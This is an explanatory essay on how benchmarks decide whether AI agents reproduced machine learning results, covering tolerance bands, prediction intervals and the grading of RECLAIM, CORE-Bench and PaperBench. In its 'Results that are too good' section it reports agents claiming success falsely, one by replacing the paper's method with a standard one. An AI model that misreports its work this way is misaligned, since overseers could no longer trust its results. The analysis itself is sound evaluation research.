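| Text classifier, drug tweets | 84.6% | 2.65 | 4.2 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME'24 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 1.4 | About 80% |

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so a rerun can pass only by getting exactly as many right as the original did. The last row accounts for this. The same 5% rule is far too loose for ResNet-50 and close to useless for AIME'24.

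The formula also assumes that the reported value wasn't selected from several runs. If it is the best of five and σ is 2.65%, the false-fail rate for a 5% band rises from 18% to roughly 28%.

One of the RECLAIM runs may be a false fail of this general kind. MiniMax-M2.7 trained a language model that solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems, against a target of about 46%. The grader judged the run faithful to the authors' pipeline and gave it a 6. The original paper describes a test of 300 questions, but the file its authors released had 200. If the two sets are separate samples, the choice of questions alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a shortfall of 7 points isn't very surprising. If they overlap, which they may well do, chance is a less convincing explanation. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate agent error from seed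 and hardware variation in the 76 faithful runs that missed the target.

### Five per cent of what?

The width of a 5% band depends on whether the paper reports accuracy or error, as with the 3% rules applied to SharpZO earlier. For SharpZO, 5% of the accuracy is 3.97 points, while 5% of the corresponding error rate is 1.03 points. A rule applied to the error rate therefore accepts accuracies from 78.39% to 80.45%, a band about a quarter as wide as the one based on accuracy.

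For accuracies above 50%, a fixed percentage of the error rate gives a narrower band than the same percentage of the accuracy, and near 100% the difference is large. One RECLAIM target is an average precision of 98.89%, for a system that predicts links between the users and pages of Wikipedia. A 5% band around that score reaches down to 93.95%, and its upper end is above 100%, which no result can reach. Muse Spark 1.2 ran the experiment with five seeds and got values between 98.88% and 98.92%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, so the lower limit is about 300 standard deviations below its results. A band of 5% of the distance from a perfect score would run from 98.83% to 98.95%, and all five runs would still pass.

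Other metrics have the same problem in less obvious forms. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, is the exponential of the loss that training reduces. A 5% band around a reported perplexity of 25.76 runs from 24.47 to 27.05. The corresponding loss is 3.25, and a 5% band around it allows perplexities from 21.90 to 30.30. Researchers use both measures, so whether a result counts as reproduced can depend on which one the rule is applied to.

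A percentage tolerance also fails when the reported value is zero. One RECLAIM target is a distance of about 0 cm, so a 5% tolerance allows almost no deviation.

An absolute band avoids some of this, because two percentage points are the same whether a paper reports accuracy or error. But an absolute band needs a unit, and RECLAIM's targets include memory use in kilobytes, image quality in decibels and an average return of 891.7 in a decision-making task. A benchmark with such a mixture would have to choose a separate band for every metric. This is probably the best reason for using a percentage, though a benchmark could easily use a fixed number of points for accuracies and a percentage for the other metrics.

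Even a single model can pass on one metric and fail on another. Petrov and Macdonald tested one version of BERT4Rec on a dataset of film ratings. On their first metric, how often the correct film appears in the top ten, it came within 3.90% of the original. On the second, which also gives credit for a higher position in the list, it was 5.29% below, so only the first result counted as reproduced.

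### When the baseline passes

The band has to be narrower than the improvement that a paper claims. Otherwise someone could run only the old method and still match the reported value. For example, if higher scores are better and a method improves on its baseline by less than 5.26%, the baseline's score is within 5% of the method's.

The BERT4Rec paper reports a 5.31% advantage over SASRec on a video game dataset, using the measure that accounts for ranking position. SASRec's score is therefore 5.04% below BERT4Rec's, so a reproduction of BERT4Rec that only matched SASRec's score would miss the 5% band by 0.04 percentage points.

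SharpZO is safer because its two closest rivals on EuroSAT, ZIP and BlackVIP, both score below the band, though ZIP is only 1.26 points short. If ZIP's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), about a quarter of its runs would pass as SharpZO. That much variation is plausible, since Yang and colleagues describe the training of both rivals as high in variance. Both weakened versions of SharpZO from the paper's ablations also score within the band.

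In another RECLAIM paper, the baseline does fall inside the band. The paper proposes LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how a language model rescales the signals between its layers. It reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. The 5% band extends to 27.05, so an agent that trained the ordinary model by mistake could match the target.

This mistake could have happened, because an inconsistent name in the released code stopped the scaling from taking effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found and fixed the naming error, then trained both models. It got 24.93 with the scaling and 25.07 without. Both results are inside the band, and the one without the scaling is closer to the reported 25.76. The improvement from scaling shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. The grader noted the narrower gap, recorded it as a deviation caused by using a single seed, and gave the run an 8.

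This result is hard to call a clear success. The agent worked carefully and its number was close to the paper's, but the paper claims that scaling helps, and most of that benefit did not appear. With only one run of each model, nobody can tell whether the benefit is really that small or the seeds were unlucky.

An experiment can also fall within the band when it differs from the original in other ways. One of the BERT4Rec versions that matched the original results represents each item with 256 numbers, while the original code uses 64. On the largest dataset, that version scored 0.86% below the original on the top-ten measure, and another version scored 4.63% below it. Both counted as reproductions of the same score, although a statistical test over the users found a significant difference between them.

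RECLAIM's grader is partly meant to catch this. It checks the code and data as well as the number, and a serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper, forces the score to zero. These checks make the wide band less dangerous than it would be alone, but the LayerNorm Scaling run shows their limit, because the agent had done nothing wrong.

### Results that are too good

A two-sided rule rejects results that are much better than the reported value as well as those that are much worse. A one-sided rule rejects only the much worse ones. With the same 5% margin and σ of 2.65%, a one-sided rule would reject 9% of faithful runs instead of 18%, because it would accept those that happen to beat the reported value by more than 5%.

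An unexpectedly good result is often a sign that someone has run a different experiment, so failing a run for doing too well is less unfair than it seems. Two of the runs that Salunkhe and colleagues describe in detail went wrong in this way.

In the first case, the target was a program that plans routes through 5,000 points. The paper reports that with a certain option turned off, the program's routes are 3.25% longer than the best ones. Qwen3.6-27B got 2.86% and reported a successful reproduction, noting that its result was better than the paper's. But a bug in the released code kept the option on whatever the user typed, and 2.86% is what the paper reports with the option on. The two-sided band, from 3.09% to 3.41%, excludes this result, but a one-sided rule would have accepted it.

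In the second case, Muse Spark 1.2 had to train a heavily compressed image classifier with a new method and reach 79.01% accuracy. Its version of the method barely learned, reaching 11.80% after two passes through the data. The agent switched to a standard method, reached 89.26% and claimed success. That result is above the two-sided band's upper limit of 82.96%. The grader gave the run a zero for replacing the method the paper was about.

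RECLAIM uses one-sided conditions for the 35 papers where the result has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. How strict these are depends on where the limit lies. One paper has a limit of 0.92 and a reported value of 0.933, which leaves some room. Other thresholds, such as an image quality of 30.61 decibels or a success rate of 100%, look like the papers' own results. If a run has to equal or beat the reported value, a faithful run of an experiment with continuous results will fail half the time.

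### The case for a fixed band

A fixed band is easy to state and apply, and it treats every agent the same. Benchmark organizers can announce it before they see any results, which stops them from widening it for a run they like. It also works when a paper reports only one number, which is why Petrov and Macdonald chose theirs.

The alternative is to measure how much results vary between runs. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that running each of their 100 experiments once takes about 1,150 hours in total on an H100, a GPU common in AI research. At their price of $2 an hour, ten runs of each would cost about $23,000, nearly five times what they spent on all the agents' attempts, and someone would first have to get every experiment working.

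Many failures are so large that the exact percentage makes no difference. With its default settings, the original BERT4Rec code scored between 25% and 64% below the published top-ten results on the four datasets. It would have failed with a band of 3%, 5% or 20%. The failure led Petrov and Macdonald to look for a cause, and they found that the default settings stopped training far too early. After almost 11 hours of training instead of 42 minutes, the code came within 5% of the published top-ten score on the film ratings.

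## Can the tolerance be derived from how much results vary?

A 5% band has the same relative width whether an experiment's results barely vary or swing by several points. The alternative is to run the experiment a few times, measure the spread, and make the band wide enough that the result of one more run should fall inside it. This band is usually a prediction interval. Spence and Stanley (2016) worked out such intervals in *Prediction Interval* for psychologists who wanted to know what a replication might show, and CORE-Bench later used them to grade AI agents.

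### From a few runs to a band

Suppose that someone trains SharpZO three times on EuroSAT and gets 78.4%, 79.4% and 80.4% (invented figures). A 95% prediction interval takes four steps.

1. Average the runs. Here the mean is 79.4%.
2. Calculate the standard deviation, s. The runs differ from the mean by −1, 0 and +1 points. The squares add up to 2, dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives 1, and the square root is 1 point.
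3. Allow for two errors at once. A new run will miss the true mean, with variance σ², and the average of n runs also misses it, with variance σ²/n. The gap between the new run and the average therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n).
4. Multiply by t. If σ were known, 1.96 would cover 95% of new runs. An estimate from three runs is often much too small, so the multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which allows for this. For three runs it is 4.30.

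The result is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For the three runs, this gives 79.4 ± 4.97, or 74.4% to 84.4%. The rerun at 77.9% passes easily. The band is wider than the one from the 5% rule, and its lower end is just above the 74.19% that ZIP, the older method, scored.

More runs narrow the band quickly at first. Its half-width is 4.97s for three runs, 3.04s for five and 2.37s for ten, and it approaches 1.96s as the number of runs grows. Ten runs with the same mean and spread would give a band of 77.0% to 81.8%.

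A confidence interval estimates where the true mean lies, but people often mistake it for the range in which a new run should fall. Its half-width is t × s/√n, which shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, while a single new run still varies as much as before. Someone who uses a 95% confidence interval as a tolerance band will therefore reject a larger share of faithful runs the more runs they use to estimate the mean.

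| Earlier runs | Half-width, prediction interval | Half-width, confidence interval | Faithful runs inside the confidence interval | Flawed runs inside the prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97s | 2.48s | 84% | 68% |
| 5 | 3.04s | 1.24s | 68% | 45% |
| 10 | 2.37s | 0.72s | 49% | 28% |

The last column assumes that results are normally distributed and that a flawed program's results average three standard deviations below the correct ones. A prediction interval from three runs keeps false fails at 5%, but an interval that wide also passes about two thirds of the flawed program's results.

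The 5% is also an average over all the intervals that three runs might have produced. A benchmark computes one interval per result and applies it to every agent, so an interval that is too narrow or too wide by chance affects how all of them are judged. One in ten three-run intervals is narrower than ±1.6 true standard deviations, and one in ten is wider than ±7.5.

Even so, the method corrects the worst mismatches between a fixed percentage and how much results vary. ResNet-50 on ImageNet has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so three runs would typically give a band of about half a point either side, compared with 3.9 points under the 5% rule. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on the 30 questions of AIME'24, an s of 4.8 points gives a band of 24 points either side of 28.7%. That band would accept almost any competent model of similar size, which is appropriate because one run on 30 questions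 can establish very little.

### CORE-Bench's three manual runs

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The papers came from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish runnable "capsules" of code, data and software. On the hardest of the three levels, an agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software, work out which command to run, and answer one to eight questions about the output. The answer might be a model's test accuracy or the label on a graph's axis.

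To grade the answers, the researchers ran every capsule three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval from the three results. An agent passes a task only if all its answers are right, with each numerical answer inside its interval.

Requiring every answer to be correct protects against guessing, but it also makes faithful runs fail more often. If answers vary independently and a faithful run has a 95% chance of passing each question, it passes a task with two questions 90% of the time and a task with eight questions 66% of the time. This hardly mattered in practice, because only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied. A faithful attempt at the whole collection would fail, on average, less than one question by chance.

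There were so few because Siegel and colleagues had selected for low variance. They rejected one capsule after two runs printed probabilities of 0.42 and 0.78. An interval based on those two runs would have extended about four units in each direction, so any probability between 0 and 1 would have passed.

The intervals surround the output of the code, not the number in the paper, so an agent can pass even if the paper's code no longer gives the published value. Siegel and colleagues say they set out to measure whether agents can run a paper's code, not whether the paper's results are correct. They produced the spread themselves, so they did not need papers to report one.

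### When the three runs are identical

The formula fails on the questions that look easiest, where all three runs give exactly the same number. In that case s is zero, so the interval has zero width and an answer must match that number to the last stored digit. A different processor or library version can change that digit through rounding alone, so an agent could run the code perfectly and still fail.

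Hardly anyone noticed CORE-Bench's grading errors for more than a year, because most attempts at the hardest tasks failed while installing software, before small numerical differences could matter. The best agent solved about 21% of those tasks when the benchmark came out. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini tested Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's team, reports problems in nine of the 45 test tasks. In eight of them, the grader had rejected answers that the team accepted after checking by hand. Some had tiny floating-point differences, and others answered a vague question in a reasonable way that the team had not expected. The team removed the ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer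 works.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, fuller check that found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had grading errors, three had faulty or unclear questions, one had a wrong reference answer and four were impossible to solve. The researchers repaired the intervals by adding a small margin at each end, using the default settings of `np.isclose`, a standard Python function for comparing numbers. For numbers of ordinary size, this allows a difference of about one part in 100,000.

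That margin covers floating-point differences but not rounding. In one task, the code computes a score of 0.4929241, which appears in full in a graph's title but as 0.493 in its legend. The two differ by about 15 parts in 100,000, so Nadgir and colleagues had to accept both explicitly. They also accepted unrounded answers wherever the reference answer was rounded.

Results can also vary even when the first few runs agree. For one question, three manual runs had given the same answer, the label of a line on a graph. After several agents failed the question without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that the answer could change. If a program gives one answer four times out of five and another answer otherwise, three runs will agree about half the time.

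Two of their other examples come from code that does give identical results under fixed conditions. In one, the script sets its seed on the first line, so an agent that runs only the relevant part gets different random draws. In the other, the answer depends on whether the agent uses Python 3.6, as the original runs did, or Python 3.12. More runs of the same script on the same machine would have revealed neither problem, so the earlier runs have to vary in the ways that a faithful attempt may vary.

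Nadgir and colleagues also found errors in the agents' favour. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer from files already in the capsule without reproducing anything; in one of them, it only had to count rows in a spreadsheet. Adjusting the tolerance would not catch these errors, because an interval checks only the number.

### How much of the score came from grading?

Opus 4.5's score on the same benchmark rose from 42% to 95% within days. Most of the rise came from changing the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, and the rest came from grading. The benchmark's team first used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, while Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

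| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Tasks and grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original, automatic | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original, automatic | 78% |
| Claude Code | Original, corrected by hand | 95% |
| CORE-Agent | Version 1.1 | 82% |
| Claude Code | Version 1.1 | 90% |

With the grading unchanged, the new scaffold added 36 points. Correcting the grading then added 17, which is still a large gain. The model had seemed to fail more than a fifth of the tasks, but with the corrected grading it failed two.

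The last two rows come from Nadgir and colleagues, who dropped 16 of the old tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make version 1.1. On its 39 tasks, the two scaffolds are three tasks apart. This suggests that 36 points is a poor general estimate of the scaffold's effect. It doesn't show that bad grading caused the original gap, because the tasks, the time limits and the model's reasoning settings all differ from the earlier tests. The effect also depends heavily on the model. On the original tasks, Opus 4.1 scored about nine points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. On version 1.1, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's own scaffold.

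The team hand-corrected only the Opus 4.5 run with Claude Code, so it is the only run on the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with a second, validated score. The gap between its 95% and the 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold reflects different grading rules as well as different models. Some of the Sonnet answers marked wrong may also have been correct.

Once the grading was fixed, tolerance caused very few failures. Nadgir and colleagues traced 56 failures on version 1.1 and attributed two to precision or rounding. The most common cause, with 18 cases, was reporting the wrong metric or computing it wrongly.

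### Other ways to use the spread

A prediction interval rewards ignorance. The fewer and noisier the earlier runs, the wider the band and the easier it is to pass. An equivalence test reverses this by making the person who claims a match prove it. They first choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. They then compare the averages of two sets of runs and declare a match only if

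|d| + t × SE < Δ,

where d is the difference between the averages, SE is its standard error (the standard deviation of that difference) and t is the one-sided 95% value.

Suppose the original team and the reproducing team each ran SharpZO ten times and averaged 79.4% and 78.9%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The left side is 0.5 + 1.73 × 0.447, or about 1.3 points, so the results are equivalent within a margin of 1.5 points but not within 1 point. With only three runs each and the same spread, the second term alone would be 1.74 points, so the test would fail at a margin of 1.5 points even if the averages were identical.

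This is the right behaviour for anyone worried about false passes, but the test needs several runs of both the original and the reproduction. The hardest decision is how large a difference matters, and that can't be derived from run-to-run variation. For a paper that claims an improvement, a sensible margin would be some fraction of that improvement.

In 2015, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed another test, which he called "small telescopes", for whether the original study was large enough to have detected the effect that the new study finds. The replication fails if its estimate is significantly smaller than the effect that would have given the original study a 33% chance of a statistically significant result.

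For example, a paper compares five runs of a new method with five runs of a baseline, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An experiment of that size has about a one in three chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.55 points. A second team makes 20 runs of each method and finds an advantage of 0.1 points, with an upper 95% limit of 0.37. The replication fails because this limit is below 0.55. If the advantage is real, it is too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably. If the second team had found 0.4 points, the limit would have been 0.67 and the replication would not have failed, even if the paper had reported an advantage of 2 points. The test can therefore miss large exaggerations. It also can't be used if the paper reports only one run of each method, because a significance test needs more than two single runs.

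In language processing, Anya Belz and colleagues avoid a verdict altogether and report how far repeated results differ. Their measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

CV = 100 × s/mean.

Two runs with accuracies of 79.42% and 77.9% have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1.4%, before a correction that enlarges it slightly when there are few results. A continuous measure like this is more informative than a count of matching results. Siegel and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Belz and colleagues for the claim that 472 of 549 results in language processing failed to reproduce, a figure so high that the count probably treated any difference as a failure. But the CV, like a percentage band, depends on whether it is calculated from accuracies or error rates. The error rates for the same two runs give a CV of 5.0% before correction. A benchmark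 that needs a pass or a fail also still has to choose a cut-off.

### One set of replications, five success rates

The best-known example of how much the criterion matters comes from psychology. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of several hundred researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies. The first four rows of the table are the Collaboration's figures, and the last comes from Simply Statistics' *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015). Each criterion covers a slightly different subset of the studies, because some lack the necessary figures.

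| Criterion for success | Share of replications |
|---|---|
| The replication finds a statistically significant effect | 36% |
| The replicating team judges that the result replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lies in the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 68% |
| The replication's effect lies in a 95% prediction interval from the original | 72% |

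The last figure rises to 77% if effects above the interval also count as successes.

The gap between 36% and 72% comes mostly from small original studies. For a correlation r from N people, statisticians convert r to a scale on which its standard deviation is roughly 1/√(N − 3). The half-width of the prediction interval on that scale is 1.96 × √(1/(N₁ − 3) + 1/(N₂ − 3)), where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two studies. If the original found a correlation of 0.40 in 40 people and the replication tests 80, the interval, converted back to correlations, runs from 0.03 to 0.67. A replication that finds 0.05, which is hardly any relationship, therefore counts as consistent with the original, but it fails the first criterion because it is far from significant.

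Both verdicts are correct, but they answer different questions. The replication doesn't contradict the original study, but it gives almost no reason to believe in the effect. Spence and Stanley argue that researchers expect too much of replications because they underestimate how much chance can change a result. *Realistic Expectations for Replications*, a reply to their work, objects that expecting too little is just as bad. This objection is strong for a benchmark meant to catch wrong results, because a rule that nearly every result passes can't catch many wrong ones.

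Replications also shouldn't be expected to succeed 100% of the time. When two studies of equal size measure the same effect, the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary. Real studies also differ in their participants and procedures. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Replication Crisis in Psychology* describes how Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tried to estimate the failure rate to expect. They used an earlier project in which 36 laboratories had each repeated the same set of findings, compared every pair of studies, and counted how often one "replicated" the other. Machine learning researchers could test any tolerance rule the same way, and more easily. With twenty faithful runs of an experiment, they can apply the rule to all 190 pairs and count how many it rejects.

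### When the paper gives one number

All of these methods need a spread, and many papers don't report one. Nadgir and colleagues asked five people to reproduce 20 papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. Only one of the ten targets from machine learning papers came with a plus-or-minus figure.

They solved this by building the interval from the new runs and checking whether the reported value fell inside it. The formula is the same because, if the reproduction is faithful, the paper's number is just one more run. They ran the code once, rounded the result to as many decimals as the paper printed, and stopped if the two agreed. Otherwise, they ran it twice more and computed a 95% interval from the three results. Of the 50 attempts, 26 matched exactly, seven matched only because of the interval, and 17 failed, five of them only because time ran out.

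Rounding the results first handles floating-point differences, but a program that repeats exactly still gives an interval with almost no width. A worse problem is that a careless reproduction with erratic results gets a wide interval, so it passes more easily than a careful one. If three runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, any reported value within 15 points of their average would pass. Limiting the interval's width would prevent this, but choosing the limit again means deciding how large a difference matters.

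The method still works fairly well when a paper reports its best run. If the reported value is the best of five, the false-fail rate of a three-run interval rises only from 5% to about 8%, mainly because the interval is already so wide.

If even three runs are too many, a reproducer can use a standard deviation, σ, from similar experiments. For one reported value and one rerun, the 95% band is 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, either side. Petrov and Macdonald took a σ of 2.65% from similar experiments and set their tolerance for BERT4Rec at 5%, but this formula would have given them 7.3%. Averaging more reruns narrows the band only to a limit, because the reported value still comes from a single run. With ten reruns the band is 2.06σ either side, and no number of reruns brings it below 1.96σ.

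A reproducer who doesn't trust a σ borrowed from other models can instead calculate how large σ would have to be for the two results to agree. For SharpZO, the gap between 79.42% and 77.9% is 1.52 points, and dividing by 2.77 gives 0.55. The rerun is compatible with the paper if the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is more than 0.55 points; if it is less, something else probably differs. The standard deviations that Zhuang and colleagues measured for image classifiers range from 0.10 points for ResNet-50 to 0.91 for the small network, so a few more runs of SharpZO would give a better estimate than any borrowed figure.

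## When is it enough to match the trend?

A tolerance band tests whether a new number is close to an old one. But most machine learning papers use their numbers to support a comparison, such as "SharpZO beats ZIP" or "removing this component lowers accuracy". To check such a claim, a reproducer can run both versions, ignore the absolute values and see whether the order is the same.

### Why the order can matter more than the number

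A different setup often moves the scores of a method and its baseline together. Suppose a paper reports 79.4% for its method and 75.0% for the baseline, and a second team gets 75.2% and 70.8% because its evaluation software misreads some of the answers. The method's new score is just below 75.43%, the lowest score within 5% of the original, but its lead is still 4.4 points, so anyone choosing between the two methods would make the same choice.

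Changing the inference backend or the computer cluster often shifts a score by a few points. A rule based on absolute scores counts these shifts against the reproduction, although they may be irrelevant to the paper's conclusion.

The argument works only if the results being compared come from the same setup. When Yang and colleagues reran ZIP on EuroSAT, their result differed from the published figure by more than SharpZO's lead over ZIP. Comparing a new run of one method with a published number for another can easily create or erase a lead. Even a shared setup can favour one method or model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed the evaluation program, one model's score stayed the same and another's changed by 4.5 points.

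### How often chance produces the right order

Suppose that the better method has a true advantage of δ, that each method's results have a standard deviation of σ, and that a reproducer averages n runs of each. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), so

chance of the right order = Φ(δ√n/(√2σ)).

If method A truly beats method B by 1 point, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, comparing one run of each gives the right order 76% of the time. The table shows the chance that the new runs agree with a paper's claim that A beats B, for several true gaps.

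| True advantage of A | One run each | Five runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5σ (B is better) | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| 1σ | 76% | 94% | 99% |
| 2σ | 92% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

More runs quickly reduce false fails, but a claim with no real difference behind it still passes half the time, however many runs there are. A matching order is therefore weak evidence of a real advantage. If a reproducer initially considers a 1σ advantage and no advantage equally likely, a pass on single runs raises the probability of a real advantage from 50% to 60%. Even unlimited runs would raise it only to 67% if the reproducer looks only at which method came out ahead.

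One remedy is to require a lead larger than chance would usually produce. If σ is 1 point and each method gets five runs, the lead has to exceed 1.04 points to limit false passes to 5%. But with that threshold, a faithful reproduction of a true 1-point advantage fails slightly more than half the time. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes about 22 runs of each method.

Pairing the runs reduces the number needed. If both methods use the same data split in each pair, their results tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ². At ρ = 0.8, a single pair gives the right order 94% of the time, as often as five separate runs of each method. Pairing also makes it easier to meet a threshold for the size of the lead. Without a threshold, though, a claim that one method is better still passes half the time when the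 two perform equally well.

Checking more comparisons also makes a chance match less likely. If a paper ranks k methods, a random order has a 1 in k! chance of matching, which is 1 in 6 for three methods, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. But a faithful run is also less likely to match a full ranking. Three methods spaced 1σ apart come out in the right order only 54% of the time when each is run once.

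The same trade-off applies when a method wins on several datasets. The BERT4Rec paper reported a win over SASRec on all four of its datasets. With one run of each method per dataset, a method would win on all four again one time in 16 if the two were equally good, and only a third of the time if it had a true 1σ advantage on every dataset. On eleven datasets, the number in the SharpZO paper, those chances fall to 1 in 2,048 and 5%. Requiring at least nine wins out of eleven is more sensible, because an equally good method would pass 3% of the time and the better method 49%. These figures assume the datasets are independent, which is optimistic, since a mistake that favours one method on one dataset will probably favour it on others.

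### When one side is broken

Repeating the runs protects against luck but not against mistakes. If someone sets the baseline's learning rate so badly that the baseline hardly trains, the new method will win every time. A faulty version of the new method can also win if the fault reduces its performance by less than the method's normal lead. Both weakened SharpZO variants in the paper's ablations still beat ZIP.

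RECLAIM's grading rules deal with part of this problem. Salunkhe and colleagues tell the grader never to use the 5% band for relational claims, because a method can score within 5% of its baseline and still lose to it. The grader applies a strict inequality instead, so 41% against 40% passes. Both numbers should come from the agent's own measurements "where applicable", and the grader has to check the baseline as thoroughly as the method. It counts as a flaw in the evidence if the agent didn't run the baseline, weakened it or copied it.

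The one exception is that the agent may use baseline results released with the paper, as long as it ran the new method itself. This saves compute, but it allows the kind of mixed comparison that would have been very misleading for ZIP.

The rules also distinguish a claim that a method is better from a claim about how much better it is. For a claim such as "+5 points", the grader compares the measured gain with the claimed gain and may apply the 5% tolerance to that difference, so the measured gain must fall between 4.75 and 5.25 points. If the method and baseline scores in both the paper and the reproduction vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, only about 10% of faithful reproductions would fall in that range. More than 99.9% would pass if they only had to beat the baseline. Only one of the 100 RECLAIM papers has a target for the size of a gain, so the problem hardly affects the benchmark's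 scores, but a benchmark that used the rule widely would reject most faithful reproductions.

Whether matching the trend is enough depends largely on how the benchmark's builders classify a claim before anyone runs it, as a comparison or as a point estimate. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that a comparison doesn't become a point estimate just because it quotes a number. Yet the SharpZO and LayerNorm Scaling papers both claim improvements, and the target for each is a single number, so an agent can pass without running the baseline.

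### What PaperBench asks for

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ask AI agents to reproduce 20 papers from the machine learning conference ICML 2024 without seeing the original code. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors, then submits its own code with a script that runs every experiment. The benchmark runs the script on a clean machine, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

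For each paper, the benchmark's team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements. A language model marks each of the smallest requirements, 8,316 across the 20 rubrics, as met or not met. The replication score is a weighted average of these marks. A Code Development requirement is met if the code looks correct, an Execution requirement if the code ran, and a Result Match requirement if the output shows what the paper found.

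One Result Match requirement concerns a method for predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. The agent's results must show that removing one term from the method "reduces the average F1-score for all model, dataset and fine-tuning setups". The requirement doesn't specify the size of the reduction, so a drop from 60 to 59.9 would meet it just as a drop from 60 to 30 would.

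The requirement accepts an effect of any size, but the trend must hold in all setups, so a single exception means failure. With six setups (an assumed number) and one run of each version per setup, a term that made no difference would pass 1.6% of the time. A term with a true effect of 1σ in every setup would still pass only 19% of the time.

To meet the corresponding Execution requirement, the code only has to evaluate the method without the term on the listed setups and record the scores. So an agent whose scores change in the wrong direction in one setup loses the Result Match mark but can keep the Execution mark.

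For Result Match requirements, the grading model receives the script, its log and its output files, but not the rest of the source code. A faulty program that happens to produce the right order can therefore earn the mark, and it can be penalized for the fault only under the Code Development requirements. Starace and colleagues write that matching the results replicates a paper "by definition", but this is hard to accept when a match means only that one average is lower than another.

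### How two replication studies counted success

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports his attempts to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He counted 162 of them, or 63.5%, as reproduced. His criterion puts comparisons first and numbers last:

- His own code had to confirm at least 75% of the paper's claims.
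- If a paper claimed an improvement of several orders of magnitude, the same order of magnitude was enough. A method that ran 300 times faster could confirm a claim of 700 times, because such ratios depend heavily on how efficiently someone writes each program.
- If a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the method's rankings had to agree.
- As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the reported numbers, or better. For results without numbers, such as generated images, he compared the two by eye.

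The ranking rule protects strongly against luck when there are many tasks. Suppose a new method is the most accurate of five on 19 out of 20 tasks. If all five methods were equally good and the tasks were independent, the new method would win even 17 or more tasks less than once in a billion attempts.

Raff's example of the rule contains an arithmetic error. If a method wins on 95% of tasks, he requires a reproduction to win on 95% × 90% of the same tasks, which he gives as 81%. The correct product is 85.5%. If the original method wins on 19 of 20 tasks, a reproduction must repeat at least 17 of those wins to reach 81%, or 18 to reach 85.5%. A faithful implementation with a 90% chance of repeating each win would pass 71% of the time at the 81% threshold and 42% of the time at 85.5%.

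The rule about claims gives less protection against chance agreement. If a paper makes four claims, each a comparison with no real difference behind it, a reproducer will confirm at least three of them 31% of the time. The rate also depends on how the reproducer divides the paper into claims, and Raff doesn't explain how to do this.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (AAAI 2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset or function. Using the outcome and analysis levels from Gundersen's earlier work, they called a new result identical if the outcome was the same, consistent if the outcome differed but the conclusion was the same, and a failure otherwise.

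A paper counted as a success if all its completed experiments were identical or consistent, a partial success if some failed, and a failure if all of them did. Eight papers needed data or hardware that the researchers couldn't get. Of the other 22, six were successes, five partial successes and six failures. The remaining five gave no result, mostly because the researchers used up the 40 hours they had set aside for each paper. Six of the seven papers that shared code and data succeeded at least partly, compared with five of the fifteen that shared only data.

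These labels can be misleading because they ignore unfinished experiments. One paper counts as a success although the researchers completed only one of its ten experiments. Another counts as a partial success. The researchers completed all 46 of its experiments, and 17 results were identical, 17 were consistent and 12 were failures. Those 34 agreements are surely better evidence than the first paper's one. They are also 73.9% of the total, so if each experiment were a claim, the second paper would miss Raff's 75% threshold by one experiment.

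The results for each paper make it possible to apply other rules to the same work.

| Rule | Papers that pass, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| At least one experiment is identical or consistent | 11 |
| Every completed experiment is identical or consistent | 6 |
| At least one experiment is identical | 4 |
| At least 75% of all the paper's experiments are identical or consistent | 2 |
| Every completed experiment is identical | 1 |

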